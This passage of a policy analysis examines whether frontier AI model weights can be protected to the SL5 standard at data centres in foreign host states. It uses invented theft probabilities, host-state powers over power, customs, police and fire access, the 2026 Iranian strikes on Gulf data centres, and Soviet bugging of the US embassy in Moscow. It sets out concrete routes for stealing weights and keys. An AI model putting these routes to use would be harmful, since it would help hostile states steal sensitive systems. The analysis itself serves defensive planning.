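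Nevo notes that the US government has declined to share some of its anti-tamper technology because it is sensitive. A secret device may therefore already work better than anything on the market, but developers who can't get it can't use it to protect their weights. The US government might also hesitate to install such a device in a building where a foreign government could study it.

An offshore site that opens this year may be harder or impossible to secure at first, but that could change as its hardware is replaced. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put the working life of chips and servers at three to six years, so a campus would go through several generations of them. A later generation could offer better protection if chipmakers have designed it in, which takes years according to Thiergart and colleagues. A developer could reasonably build abroad now with shielding and secure enclosures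 installed from the start, keep its most valuable models at home, and reconsider that choice when it replaces the hardware.

### The weaker argument in numbers

Nobody has published reliable probabilities for the theft of weights, but invented ones can illustrate the weaker argument, that an offshore site is harder to secure. Suppose a top-priority operation has a 10 percent chance of success through the routes present at a home site, and the host adds an independent route with a 15 percent chance. The operation fails only if all of these routes fail, which happens 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5 percent of the time, so the attacker's total chance of success rises from 10 percent to 23.5 percent.

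The total does not depend much on whether the routes are independent. It would be 15 percent if the two routes always succeeded together and 25 percent if they never did. The larger uncertainty is whether the ordinary routes stay at 10 percent. If Pilz is right that American agencies are less able to prevent theft abroad, these routes become more dangerous too. Closer monitoring of staff, which some host countries may allow, would make them less dangerous, so a foreign site may be able to close some routes.

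| Invented case | Ordinary routes | Host's route | Total chance of theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| New site at home | 10% | None | 10% |
| Equally good site abroad | 10% | 15% | 23.5% |
| Same site abroad, with weaker help from home agencies | 20% | 15% | 32% |
| Site abroad with every ordinary route closed | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| Older site at home | 30% | None | 30% |
| Older home site and new foreign site, each with a copy | 30% at home, 10% abroad | 15% | 46% |

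The result can reverse if the home site is the older one. Thiergart and colleagues warn that developers cannot retrofit SL5 capabilities at short notice, so an ordinary commercial hall in Virginia might leave open routes that a purpose-built site abroad closes. With these numbers, moving the weights to the foreign site would cut the chance of theft from 30 to 23.5 percent. But no building abroad can bring the risk below 15 percent, because the host's route alone carries that much risk, so the foreign site can never beat the new site at home. The case for going abroad then rests on getting a secure building sooner.

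The reversal also requires the developer to remove the weights from the old site. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data as a way around an otherwise strong defence. A company that keeps the old copy and adds one abroad gives the attacker two chances, and in the example the risk rises to 46 percent. Companies build abroad mainly to get more computing capacity, so many will want to use both sites.

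On these figures, the foreign site might still meet SL5, because it would defeat more than three-quarters of the top-priority operations against it. That may not reassure the developer much. If a site faced three such operations, independent of each other and equally likely to succeed at that site, the chance of at least one success would be 55 percent abroad and 27 percent at the new home site.

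A host country can also weaken several defences at once, while RAND's SL5 benchmark calls for eight independent layers of security. If each layer stopped half of the attacks that reached it, one attack in 256 would get through all eight. If the host could disable four of them, for instance by controlling the guards' licences, the customs shed, the power supply and the local staff's records, one in 16 would get through.

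### The arguments applied to three hosts

The United Kingdom, a close ally with a strong intelligence service, would probably need little help to steal weights from a site on its own soil. But it has little reason to, since the theft would put at risk an intelligence partnership worth more than one model. Brookings cautions that even close allies have their own legal and intelligence frameworks, which do not always match American interests. If the impossibility argument applies to every state that is able to break in, it rules out Britain, however good Britain is at catching foreign spies. It is more sensible to apply the argument only to states that might steal the weights or help someone else steal them. Britain is then no longer a likely thief, and the main worry is infiltration by a third state. If that adds an independent route with a 2 percent chance, the total in the invented example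 rises only from 10 to 11.8 percent.

A Gulf monarchy with ties to several powers has less expertise and more opportunity to act as an accomplice. Transformer reported that by late 2024 G42 had said it was cutting ties to Chinese suppliers, seemingly to ease American concerns. That suggests American pressure works, but also that G42 had such ties. Since the UAE's national security adviser controls G42, a developer could not count on the company to resist a request from the security services. However, *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that the Emirati and Saudi partnerships vary significantly in how much operational control the American side has.

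A host government's loyalties can also change while a data centre is in use. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* describes Abu Dhabi and Riyadh coping with the economic and security fallout of an American-led war on Iran, when they might have hoped that AI deals would commit the United States to defending them. A government that feels let down has more reason to seek other allies. The argument that an offshore site is impossible to secure is strongest for this kind of host, because a capable ally could supply the skills and the host could supply the access, leaving the hardware as the main obstacle.

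The home state is the hardest case for the argument. The United States is a top-tier cyber power and can enter any building in Texas. If the hardware premise is true, no American site can keep its weights from the American government, so on a strict reading no site in Texas can meet SL5 either. RAND and the SL5 Task Force avoid this result by treating the home government as a source of vetting, advice and protection, which in practice leaves it off the list of attackers.

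That is a reasonable choice for an American company, but once a developer may leave out a government it trusts, being on foreign soil alone no longer makes SL5 impossible. The developer has to judge whether the host would steal the weights or help a rival, and whether the host's security services could keep that rival out. An American company has to make the same judgement about its own government, whose agencies foreign spies have also penetrated. Building abroad means relying on a second government, and a rival might need to infiltrate only the weaker of the two.

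## What a host state can do with access, utilities, customs and police

Every state can send inspectors and fire crews into a building on its territory, search it, cut off its power and water, hold its shipments at the border, and arrest its staff. A data centre abroad also depends on the host state for permits, electricity, customs clearance for its servers, and police protection. The host therefore seldom needs a pretext to use these powers, and the operator may not be able to tell a visit made for espionage from a routine one.

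### Land, builders, inspectors and fire crews

Hajjaji (2025), in *Tips For US Investors Eyeing Middle East Data Centers*, explains that most data centre projects in the region rely on long-term rights to use land rather than ownership. One such right is a musataha, which allows the holder to build on someone else's land. If the landlord is the state or a state company, the host state probably gains a say in later building work and another reason to visit the site.

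The host has its longest period of access during construction. Local workers spend a year or more on the walls, ducts and cable trays that will surround the Red Zones, and one of them could hide a device or leave a weak point in the shielding. Once the weights arrive, a hidden device would still need some way to send out what it picked up, but the operator would struggle to find it after the walls are closed. The best protection is to have trusted crews build the Red Zones and record every layer as they install it, which requires the host to give those crews visas.

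According to Hajjaji, telecommunications regulators often supervise data centres in the region, and their rules may include regular cybersecurity audits, reports on power use and minimum standards of physical security. An auditor may learn how the network is laid out, where the guards stand and which suppliers the operator uses, which would help someone plan a theft. Although the visit itself will be obvious, nobody outside the host government will know who reads the audit.

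An inspector who gets close to the machines could also plant hardware. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an outsider full remote control of a device. The cable would do little in a weight enclave with disabled ports and no outside connection, so the main danger is to the less protected machines around the enclave. The operator can reduce the risk by showing auditors documents in a Black Zone and keeping the systems they have a right to inspect, such as fire pumps and transformers, outside the Red Zones.

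Fire crews are harder to keep out. In England, the Fire and Rescue Services Act 2004 lets firefighters enter by force and without the occupier's consent if they reasonably believe that a fire has broken out. An operator who insisted on escorts and interlocking doors during a fire would put lives at risk. Under the American catalogue on which Thiergart and colleagues base their draft, organisations should consider the danger of delay before requiring two people to approve an action that may be urgent.

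A host that wanted to enter could therefore use a fire alarm, real or false. The operator would know that a crew had been inside, but not necessarily what each member had done. As a defence, the machines could erase their keys automatically when the last custodian leaves, and staff could inspect the machines before loading the keys again. Every false alarm would then be disruptive, and after a few of them managers may be tempted to switch off the automatic erasure. A patient host could deliberately cause false alarms to bring this about.

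The host state can also help an eavesdropper rent a room in a neighbouring building and pick up the data centre's emissions from there. The eavesdropper never touches the site and leaves no trace, but the operator can measure the emissions from outside to check that the shielding still works.

### Power, cooling and building controls

A power cut is useful to an attacker mainly because of the repairs and restart that follow. The cut itself does not give anyone the weights. The copy in a processor's working memory is lost within seconds or minutes without current, and the copy on the drives should be encrypted.

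Some servers will not restart after a sudden shutdown, and the operator may need outside technicians to repair them. If 1 percent of 10,000 servers fail and each repair takes an hour, the site's custodians (the staff who may enter a Red Zone unescorted) have to supervise 100 hours of work by visitors, probably while managers press them to hurry. The servers also need their decryption keys again. A server that someone altered during the outage may leak its keys, so staff should check each server before releasing keys to it.

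A cooling failure can have the same effect, because a full hall of AI servers overheats quickly. The authorities could also order everyone out because of a gas leak or a structural fault, which would break the rule that two custodians must always be present. The operator would notice any of these events but could rarely prove that one was deliberate. A series of unexplained outages, each followed by a visit from the same contractor, would be a better warning sign than any single outage.

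Brookings notes that American developers are already building power plants next to their data centres, mainly to avoid waiting for a grid connection. Doing the same abroad would protect operators from the host's easiest way of cutting their power, which is to disconnect them from the grid. The plant would still need gas from a pipeline or fuel from lorries, however, and the host could block both for longer than the few days that a site's stored diesel would last.

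The host can also use the electricity supply to monitor the site. A utility needs a meter there, and nobody would notice if it recorded more than billing requires. The readings would show when a large training run starts and stops, but they would be a very poor way to steal the weights. Even if each reading revealed one bit of a 2-terabyte model, a meter taking 1,000 readings a second would need about 500 years. A 256-bit encryption key would take a quarter of a second at that rate, so keys are the more realistic target. Recovering a key would normally require measurements close to the chip that uses it, because the load of a whole data centre masks the signal from a single processor. The power conditioning in the SL5 draft should block any remaining signal.

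FAI finds that the computers that run pumps, chillers and circuit breakers become more important to protect when the attacker is a state. The host's utilities and safety inspectors may have legitimate connections to these computers, and someone who controls the computers can cause an outage remotely and choose when it happens. An operator can keep them off the SL5 network and make sure staff can run the cooling by hand.

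### Customs

A customs hold gives the host time alone with the hardware. New servers contain no weights, so the host would interfere with one either to alter it before it enters an enclave or to study it for a later attack. This weakens the protection provided by the draft's requirements on trusted suppliers and on preventing tampering throughout a component's life. An operator will usually know that a shipment arrived two days late, but such delays are common, and customs officers may have a legal right to break the seals. The Soviet Union is known to have tampered with equipment bound for the American embassy in Moscow.

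Spare parts carry more risk than the first large delivery. The operator plans that delivery for months, can send couriers with it and can test a sample on arrival. Spares come in small parcels, often urgently, and the host can learn from earlier shipments which parts fail most. Keeping a large stock of tested spares removes the urgency. Assigning parts to machines at random also helps, because a host that has altered a few parts can't be sure that one will end up in a machine that holds weights. Neither measure protects a site if the host has altered a whole shipment.

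Hardware leaving the site can contain the weights. At a site with 50,000 drives, of which 1 percent fail each year, about ten drives fail each week. A drive that no longer works in a server may still be readable in a laboratory, and manufacturers often want faulty parts back under warranty. Encryption should protect the data, but one mistake in encrypting one drive would be enough to expose the weights, and the operator might never learn that somebody had copied them.

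Under the draft, each AI chip contains a permanent identity key, which it uses to prove to other machines that it is genuine. Someone who extracted the key from a failed chip that had been discarded might be able to build an impostor that other machines would trust. The operator should therefore cancel a chip's identity as soon as the chip fails.

The best rule is that nothing that has been inside a weight enclave leaves the site intact. Staff shred the drives and chips on site while two custodians watch, and the company gives up its warranty claims on them. Customs officers then have no intact drives or chips to hold on the way out. An operator can do more to limit customs than any of the host's other three powers without the host's agreement, though only for outgoing goods.

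### Search warrants, decryption orders and detention

Unlike the other powers, police powers can force the operator's own staff to hand over the weights. A court or prosecutor can order someone to decrypt the data, so the attacker does not have to defeat the hardware. The details of the law vary considerably between countries, for example between the United Kingdom and the UAE.

| | United Kingdom | United Arab Emirates |
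|---|---|---|
| Search | Magistrates issue most police warrants; ministers can authorise intelligence agencies to enter property | Public prosecutors authorise searches |
| Decryption | Prison for up to two years for defying a notice, or five in national security cases | No comparably detailed scheme; prosecutors can order people to hand over items they hold |
| Help from companies | Ministers can order telecommunications operators to be able to remove encryption that they applied | The regulator can threaten to suspend a service |
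| Detention before charge | Normally up to four days; up to 14 in terrorism and some national security cases | Up to 21 days on prosecutors' orders; a judge can then extend it repeatedly |

Police searching a building in England and Wales can take equipment away. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, an officer can also demand that data accessible from the premises be produced in readable form, if the officer reasonably believes that it is evidence and might otherwise be lost. Under the Intelligence Services Act 1994, a minister can issue a warrant that makes it lawful for the intelligence agencies to enter property secretly or interfere with it. The operator may never hear of the warrant.

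Under the UK's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000, officials who have lawfully obtained encrypted data can, with the right permission, serve a notice on anyone who holds the key. The grounds include national security, crime and the country's economic well-being. The recipient can usually comply by decrypting the data, and has to hand over the key only in special circumstances. The notice may also forbid the recipient to tell anyone about it, and disclosing it then carries up to five years in prison. A British technician could therefore be legally barred from warning an American employer that the data is no longer secret.

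Ministers have a broader power under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016. With a judicial commissioner's approval, they can require a telecommunications operator to maintain the ability to remove encryption that it has applied. The act defines such operators broadly, but it is uncertain whether an air-gapped data centre with no customers would count. If it did, such a requirement could conflict with RAND's rule against any backup means of access to the keys. The British government has been willing to put pressure on a large American company over encryption. In February 2025 Apple withdrew its strongest iCloud encryption from British users, after press reports that ministers had secretly ordered access to the data it protected.

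In the UAE, prosecutors have most of the powers that British law divides among magistrates, ministers and commissioners. They have a general power to demand items from whoever holds them, which would probably cover encryption keys. Investors often choose the courts of the Abu Dhabi Global Market or the Dubai International Financial Centre, which, as Hajjaji notes, apply English common law and are relatively independent. Those courts are useful in contract disputes, but they would not keep the police out of a data centre, because the UAE's federal criminal law also applies in the financial free zones.

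An operator's main defence against these orders is to ensure that nobody in the host state can obey them. If several people in the home state must jointly release each key, a technician in Abu Dhabi or London has no key to disclose. The defence is incomplete, since the keys must be in the chips while the model runs, and a search may find the machines switched on. Under the British act, someone who used to have a key must also disclose any information that would help recover it.

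Detaining an employee can give the host leverage over the company even if the employee knows nothing. The host could hold an engineer on an unrelated charge and hint at what would secure the engineer's release. The company would notice the pressure, but it might keep quiet for the engineer's sake. The host can put similar pressure on staff by threatening to cancel their families' residence permits. Postings without families, frequent rotation and a firm rule against releasing keys after a threat would all make this pressure less effective, but they would also make the jobs less attractive.

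Immigration and labour law can change who works at the site. According to Hajjaji, Saudi and Emirati rules require companies to employ local nationals in a growing number of technical and managerial roles, and penalties can include fines and sometimes suspension of a business licence. An operator can try to fill its quota with jobs that need no access to a Red Zone. If the host also delays visas for custodians from home, the site will eventually have too few people to keep two on duty at all times, and managers will have to either break the staffing rule or shut down the machines.

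### Legal claims and practical control

A host state's law applies to a data centre because the site is on its territory, and the home state's law can apply because of who runs it. Richardson, Yi and colleagues call these the territorial and nationality principles of jurisdiction in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (2026). They studied 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States and found that American companies operated 18 percent by number and 48 percent by investment value. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share was 56 percent by value.

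These figures are rough. The researchers used money as a stand-in for computing capacity and stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before the largest Gulf projects. They could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects. Still, the results suggest that two governments will often have a legal claim to the same building.

Richardson and colleagues stress that a legal claim does not by itself give a government control. Control depends on the government's power to enforce the claim, the company's cooperation and any agreements between the states. Three kinds of control matter for the weights: control of the building, the people and the keys. The host has a large advantage in controlling the building and has power over everyone physically there, while the home state can punish the company and its executives. Whichever side can actually use the keys controls them,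 whatever either country's law says.

A government that cannot seize a company's servers abroad can still gain leverage by threatening to shut the company out of its market. In 2010 the UAE's telecommunications regulator objected that BlackBerry's encrypted messages went to foreign servers, beyond the reach of national law, and announced that it would suspend BlackBerry services that October. Shortly before the deadline, it declared that BlackBerry now complied with its rules, without saying publicly what had changed.

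The United States can have the same kind of leverage over a host state. In return for Nvidia chips and other American technology, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in data centres in the United States, according to The Straits Times. Even if an Emirati prosecutor has the legal right to order a search of an American data centre, the government may decide against it to avoid endangering this deal. Such leverage protects the site better against open demands than against secret ones.

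### The host as protector

The operator also needs the host to use its powers. Private guards can delay intruders, but in most countries only the state may tap a suspect's telephone, follow a foreign intelligence officer or expel a diplomat who has tried to recruit a technician. The draft standard requires staff with sensitive access to report contacts with foreigners, and somebody then has to investigate the reports.

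The host's security service needs the names of employees whom foreigners have approached in order to protect them. But if the service is unfriendly, or has a foreign agent inside it, sharing the names would give it a list of people worth approaching. The operator could report approaches only to the home state and let its officials decide what to pass on, but this would be slower and would probably make the host's officers less helpful.

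A host can also harm a site by doing nothing. If the police take 40 minutes to answer an alarm, they may have been busy or been told to wait. Unless the operator runs unannounced drills, it would discover the problem only during a real attack. A site should therefore have enough guards of its own to hold out until help arrives from elsewhere, possibly from far away.

Air defence is the clearest case of dependence on the host state, because no company can run its own missile interceptors in a foreign country without the government's consent. Until 2026, people rarely discussed it as part of data centre security.

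### The Iranian strikes of March and July 2026

On 1 March 2026, shortly after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran, Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that drones struck two sites in the UAE directly and that a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The attacks damaged the buildings and cut off power, and according to Brookings the fire suppression systems then caused water damage.

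Within hours, local officials were deciding when Amazon could restore power at one of the sites. According to the company's status page, quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon Data Centers on Fire After Iranian Missile Strikes on Dubai*, the fire department had shut off both the supply and the generators, and Amazon was "still awaiting permission to turn the power back on". Reuters' *Amazon's AWS reports outage after UAE data centre struck by 'objects'* (2026) reported that the authorities eventually cut power to two clusters. There is no reason to think that they acted improperly.

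Amazon divides each region into availability zones, separate groups of data centres that can take over from one another after a fire or power failure. TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the attack disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once, so the usual recovery plans failed. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that, at the end of April, the company expected repairs in the UAE to take several more months.

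A second round followed in July, after the ceasefire broke down. On 21 July Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that cruise missiles had destroyed Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain. CNBC could not verify this (Nicol-Schwarz and Lim, *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain*, 2026). Satellite images later supported the claim that missiles had hit Amazon sites, according to The New York Sun's *Tech Companies Increasingly Targeted as Satellite Images Back Up Latest Claims* (2026). *Des images satellites semblent confirmer les affirmations de l'Iran* (2026) locates the sites in Zallaq and Askar and counts this as the third reported attack of the year on Amazon's facilities in Bahrain.

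In mid-September, Amazon announced that data held only in one of its UAE zones was permanently lost, and its Bahrain region was effectively offline, according to *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026).

The strikes also show that protection by the host and its allies can attract attacks. According to Brookings, Iranian state media justified the March attack on the Bahrain site by alleging that the site supported American military and intelligence work. Gulf states rely on American forces for part of their defence, and Iran was attacking them because they host those forces. Brookings adds that air defences and reinforced buildings may not stop a long campaign with cheap drones, and that no agreement with a host can guarantee a site's physical safety.

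### A damaged or evacuated site

Amazon's public statements concern lost service and lost data, and no theft is known. Any account of how such a strike would affect frontier weights is therefore an inference. The main danger is that an attack can disable several of the site's defences at once.

The most likely sequence begins with an evacuation. Guards and custodians leave, and local firefighters, soldiers and engineers take over the building. Without power, cameras and alarms stop once their batteries run down. Holes in the walls and roof breach the Red Zone's enclosure and shielding. Someone who had prepared for this could remove a few drives, and the operator would later find it almost impossible to tell whether a missing drive had been stolen or burnt.

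Somebody with more time and a better laboratory may be able to recover data that Amazon cannot restore. A company needs most of its drives and servers to work together to restart a service, but a thief might need only one readable set of files, which could be a small part of what the site held. Rubble from a weight enclave therefore needs guards until staff have found and destroyed every drive, and the host state would probably supply those guards.

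If the site encrypted its stored weights and the keys disappeared when the power failed, the ruins left by a strike would contain nothing useful. A sudden strike would then be safer for confidentiality than a slow emergency in which the machines keep running after the staff have gone. An operator in a war zone should therefore erase the site's keys as soon as staff evacuate, and keep a recovery copy in the home state.

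Recovery brings further risks. Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026) reports that the damage forced customers to move their work to other regions. A developer in the same position might hurriedly load its weights onto servers that do not meet SL5. Rebuilding would also bring in new contractors and a large shipment of replacement hardware, at a time when there would be pressure to skip inspections.

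### The UAE's plan for dispersed sites

Because of the strikes, the UAE may spread most of its AI campus across the country instead of building it all on one 26-square-kilometre site. According to the September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, some data centres may be underground, and the most sensitive ones, such as those for military data, may be inside mountains. The design may also include interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and more backup power and cooling.

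The first gigawatt, Stargate UAE, would stay where it is, with some added protection against air attack. It lies near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has attacked. In April Iran's armed forces published a video with a map that purported to show the site. G42 says it keeps the project's details under review, and Reuters could not establish how close the government was to a final decision.

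The effect of dispersal on confidentiality again has to be inferred, and it depends on how many sites hold weights. Ten equal square plots with the same total area as the original campus would need about 64 kilometres of fence in total, compared with 20 for a single square. Each site with a weight enclave would need its own guards and at least nine custodians, so ten such sites would need at least 90 custodians. They would also need ten sets of utilities and ten local fire departments.

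The chance of theft would also grow. If an attacker has a 2 percent chance of stealing the weights from any one site, the chance of a theft from at least one of ten sites is about 18 percent, assuming that each site holds a full copy and that the risks are independent. The developer could avoid most of this increase by keeping its covered models at one or two of the sites and running weaker models at the rest. Those one or two sites would be obvious targets for missiles and spies, unless the developer could hide which ones they were.

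Underground halls would probably protect secrets better than ordinary buildings, because rock weakens radio signals and a tunnel has few entrances to guard. However, the operator would depend even more on whoever dug the tunnel and lined its walls, because it is hard to inspect what is behind them. The operator would also depend more on a few shafts for air, power and cooling, which the host could block.

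Air defences would permanently place the host's soldiers and powerful radio equipment near the site. The crews of jammers and radars would have a good reason to operate antennas close to the racks, and their signals would make it harder for the operator to notice a listening device. An SL5 site in the Gulf may have to accept this risk, because it might not survive the next war without air defences.

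## What secure government buildings on foreign soil show

Nobody has run an SL5 data centre, so the nearest evidence on whether one could work abroad comes from embassies. An embassy in a rival's capital depends on the host state for land, electricity, customs clearance and police protection, while keeping secrets that the host badly wants. Two American cases from Moscow in the 1970s and 1980s are unusually well documented, and both are failures. They are not a representative sample, because governments rarely publicise their successes and some breaches are never found.

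### The typewriters in Moscow and Leningrad

From about 1976 to 1984, Soviet intelligence used devices hidden in sixteen IBM typewriters to collect text from the American embassy in Moscow and the consulate in Leningrad. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012), a history published by the National Security Agency (NSA), describes how the agency found the devices in an operation called GUNMAN.

The typewriters printed with a ball that moved to bring each character to the paper. Soviet technicians replaced the arms that controlled the ball with magnetic ones, and hid sensors and a transmitter in a metal bar inside the machine. The implant recorded each keystroke as four bits, stored up to eight keystrokes and sent them to a listening post in a radio burst. Four bits allow only sixteen codes, fewer than a typewriter has keys, so the Soviets probably had to work out some letters from context.

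The Soviets had tapped the text before anyone encrypted it, though many NSA specialists had expected to find bugs in the cipher machines. The equivalent in a data centre would be to tap data inside the processors and their memory while a model is running. At 60 words a minute, an implant like this sends about 20 bits a second, which is far too slow for weights but enough to send a 256-bit encryption key in 13 seconds.

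Soviet intelligence most likely installed the devices while customs officials had the typewriters, and NSA engineers estimated that a skilled technician needed half an hour to install each one. Maneki reports no sign that any American helped. A retired diplomatic security officer recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2024) that the Soviets could not control where each typewriter would go in the building, so they bugged as many as they could. Assigning equipment at random therefore forces an attacker to bug more machines but does not prevent tampering. The Soviets also kept improving the implant through five generations identified by the NSA, and the last bugged machines reached Moscow in January 1984.

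American inspectors came close to finding the bugs in 1978. They discovered an antenna in an embassy chimney but never worked out what it was for. A technician examined typewriters that year but X-rayed only the parts connected with electrical power, where he expected changes. He missed implants that ran on batteries. The inspectors' radio equipment, much of it from the 1950s, could not detect the implants' short radio bursts. The Soviets also transmitted in the same band as their television stations and could switch the implants off remotely during an inspection.

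In 1983 a friendly government told the United States that it had found a Soviet device in its own embassy, and the NSA concluded that American equipment was probably bugged as well. In February 1984 President Reagan approved a plan to replace every electronic machine in the Moscow embassy and examine the old ones in the United States. The head of the NSA's communications security organisation allowed 100 days for the replacement. The embassy had no central inventory, its diagrams often didn't match the machines, and the NSA could find only 50 of the 250 replacement typewriters it needed.

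Staff took each new machine apart and X-rayed it so they could later compare it with its own record. They coated components so that tampering would show, sealed the machines in plastic bags that the Soviets could not copy, and closed the crates with staples that had microscopic markings. The crates travelled as diplomatic cargo. After the first day of deliveries, the Soviets turned off the power to the embassy lift, officially for maintenance, and the Americans had to carry most of the ten tons of equipment by hand.

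About 25 people searched the old machines. On 23 July 1984 one of them noticed an extra coil in a typewriter's power switch, X-rayed the whole machine and found circuits in a metal bar. Six of the first 44 typewriters contained implants, and later searches found seven more bugged typewriters in Moscow and three in Leningrad. Nobody could establish what the Soviets had learned, partly because the State Department routinely destroyed its records every two years.

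Repeating this search at a data centre would be far more work. A rack of AI servers weighs more than a tonne, so the embassy's ten tons equal the weight of about seven racks, and a 100-megawatt site has hundreds. But the operator would have thousands of nearly identical boards, and a computer could compare their X-rays and pick out an odd one. That would work only if the host had not altered all the boards in the same way and the alteration was large enough to show up on an X-ray.

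### The new embassy building

While the typewriters were transmitting, Soviet workers were building the United States a new embassy in Moscow. Under a 1972 agreement described in the U.S. Embassy in Moscow's *About the Embassy*, the Soviet side would build the foundations and structure with its own materials, and the Americans would finish the inside of the top four of eight floors. Arthur Hartman, ambassador for much of the 1980s, recalled in an ADST oral history interview that people expected the specially built rooms to protect them and did not consider that the rooms might be compromised.

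The Soviet Union was building its own embassy in Washington at the same time, and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987) compares the two sites. The Soviets had about 30 people watching 100 American workers, while the Americans had 20 to 30 watching 600 to 800 Soviet workers. The Soviets accepted only concrete poured on site and stopped construction when they doubted a material, while the Americans accepted concrete sections cast in Soviet factories without American supervision. American blueprints also named the offices, which showed where the sensitive work would be.

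The Americans had warnings as early as 1979 that the Soviets were bugging the building. A State Department official told Congress that the supervisors had known about the bugging and that the United States had a strategy for finding the devices, according to a 1987 newspaper report on Papers Past. The strategy fell short because the Soviets had used the structure itself as a listening device. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House* (2012) recounts that they hid devices where steel beams met and turned reinforcing bars into transmitters. They also threw wrenches, pipes and unconnected electronic parts into the concrete to confuse detectors.

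The Americans stopped the work in August 1985, when the building was about 65 percent complete. The Senate committee recommended demolishing it because inspectors could never be sure they had found everything. In December 1991, the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, gave the American ambassador the plans of the bugging system. The ambassador told him that people would suspect him of leaving out a quarter of the bugs. The host had had unsupervised access for years, so even disclosing the plans could not make the building trustworthy. A developer that wanted to turn an existing foreign data centre into an SL5 site would have the same problem if local contractors had built the halls.

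Russia agreed in June 1992 to let Americans finish the US embassy in Moscow using their own design and materials. Firms with top secret clearance removed the upper storeys down to the sixth-floor slab and built four new floors and a penthouse. Armed American guards escorted the materials from Finland. The building, which cost more than $370 million, opened in May 2000. Its lower floors, which Soviet workers had built, are for public business and other low-sensitivity work.

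This solution is encouraging for data centres because it rests on the assumption that a secure area can sit on top of a compromised structure. Unlike the rooms planned in 1972, the American-built storeys have walls, floors and ceilings that the host had no part in building. A weight enclave on a foreign campus might likewise need trusted builders only for its own shell, while local firms build the offices and warehouses. However, outsiders cannot tell whether the new storeys have remained secure since 2000.

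The old embassy also showed the limits of relying on guards from home. In December 1986 a Marine guard, Sergeant Clayton Lonetree, admitted helping the KGB obtain classified material. The alarms depended on one Marine at the main guard post, so the Soviets could have exposed the whole embassy by recruiting very few people. While the investigation was still open, the Senate committee assumed as a worst case that Soviet agents had repeatedly spent hours in the most sensitive rooms. It criticised the long postings during which guards were barred from socialising with local people, and recommended limiting postings to six to nine months. The SL5 draft requires two custodians to be present at all times, which would help, though the host could still try to recruit both.

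### Current American rules for secure rooms abroad

American officials now require most of the precautions that were missing in Moscow. *ICD ICS 705 Tech Spec* details them in its specifications for the secure rooms on which the SL5 draft models its Red Zones. *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission* (2026), from the property firm Cushman & Wakefield, reports that version 1.5.1 of the specifications remains in force and that a revision is coming.

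The rules for a room abroad depend on how vulnerable the building is and on a State Department list that rates the technical espionage threat in each location. The main differences for rooms outside embassies and other diplomatic compounds are as follows.

| | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical threat and building | Critical or high threat, vulnerable building | High threat, less vulnerable building | Low or medium threat |
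| Clearance of the Americans who close up and finish the walls | Top secret | Top secret | Secret |
| Start of surveillance of uncleared workers | First work on the room, its main utilities or adjoining areas | As in Category I | First work on the room or its main utilities |
| Materials that cleared Americans may pick at random from general building stock | Up to 25 percent | Up to 25 percent | Up to 35 percent |
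| Search for bugs in a new room | Required | If the accrediting official asks for it | If the accrediting official asks for it |

American citizens and firms normally do the general construction too, although officials can allow foreign firms to do it on military bases. Nobody from a country with a critical technical threat may work on the room, so when the host is such a country, its own citizens cannot build it. Construction surveillance technicians, who have top secret clearance and training in building and espionage, watch any workers without clearance. They must be there when workers fill in a utility trench, for instance. American guards with clearances control the entrances. Local guards may search people and bags under American supervision, but may not enter the site alone.

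Materials that inspectors cannot check on site usually have to come from the United States or through another approved channel. They must travel either in containers that reveal tampering or with a courier who keeps them in sight or under physical control for the whole journey. If the courier loses sight of a shipment, nobody may use it in the secure room. When staff buy such materials locally, they choose at random among several suppliers, give no notice, take goods off the shelf and do not say what they are for. According to the Society of American Military Engineers' *Creating SCIFs That Secure and Inspire*, everything from bags of screws to whole air-handling units then goes into a locked store under American control.

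These rules show that American intelligence agencies consider it possible to keep top secret material even in countries with a critical threat. They are more reluctant to allow open storage, which means leaving the material out in the room. In Category I and II locations, the head of an intelligence organisation must approve open storage case by case, and cleared Americans must be on site around the clock. Running servers resemble open storage, so by this standard an SL5 enclave in a high-threat country would be a rare exception that a senior official had to justify.

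A private developer could copy most of these procedures but could not give its builders top secret clearances. It would also need the host's permission to bring in American crews and escorted cargo. Even the American armed forces need such permission. The Department of Defense's *UFC 4-010-05* (2023), a design manual for secure rooms, notes that agreements with the host nation also govern military construction abroad.

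### What diplomatic law protects

Embassies have legal protection that companies lack. Under the *1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations* (reproduced by the Centre for International Law, 1961), officials of the host state may enter a mission only with the consent of its head, and Article 22 makes no exception for fires. They may not search or requisition anything inside. The mission's archives are inviolable wherever they are, and nobody may open or detain the diplomatic bag, which can be a crate of equipment. The host also has a special duty to protect the premises against intrusion and damage. Applied to an offshore data centre, these rules would prevent most search warrants, customs holds and fire inspections.

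Denza, in *Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations*, notes that nearly every state has joined the convention and that compliance is high. States host each other's embassies, so a government that searches a foreign embassy can expect its own to be searched in return. A company's data centre lacks this protection unless the host state has valuable property in the company's home state.

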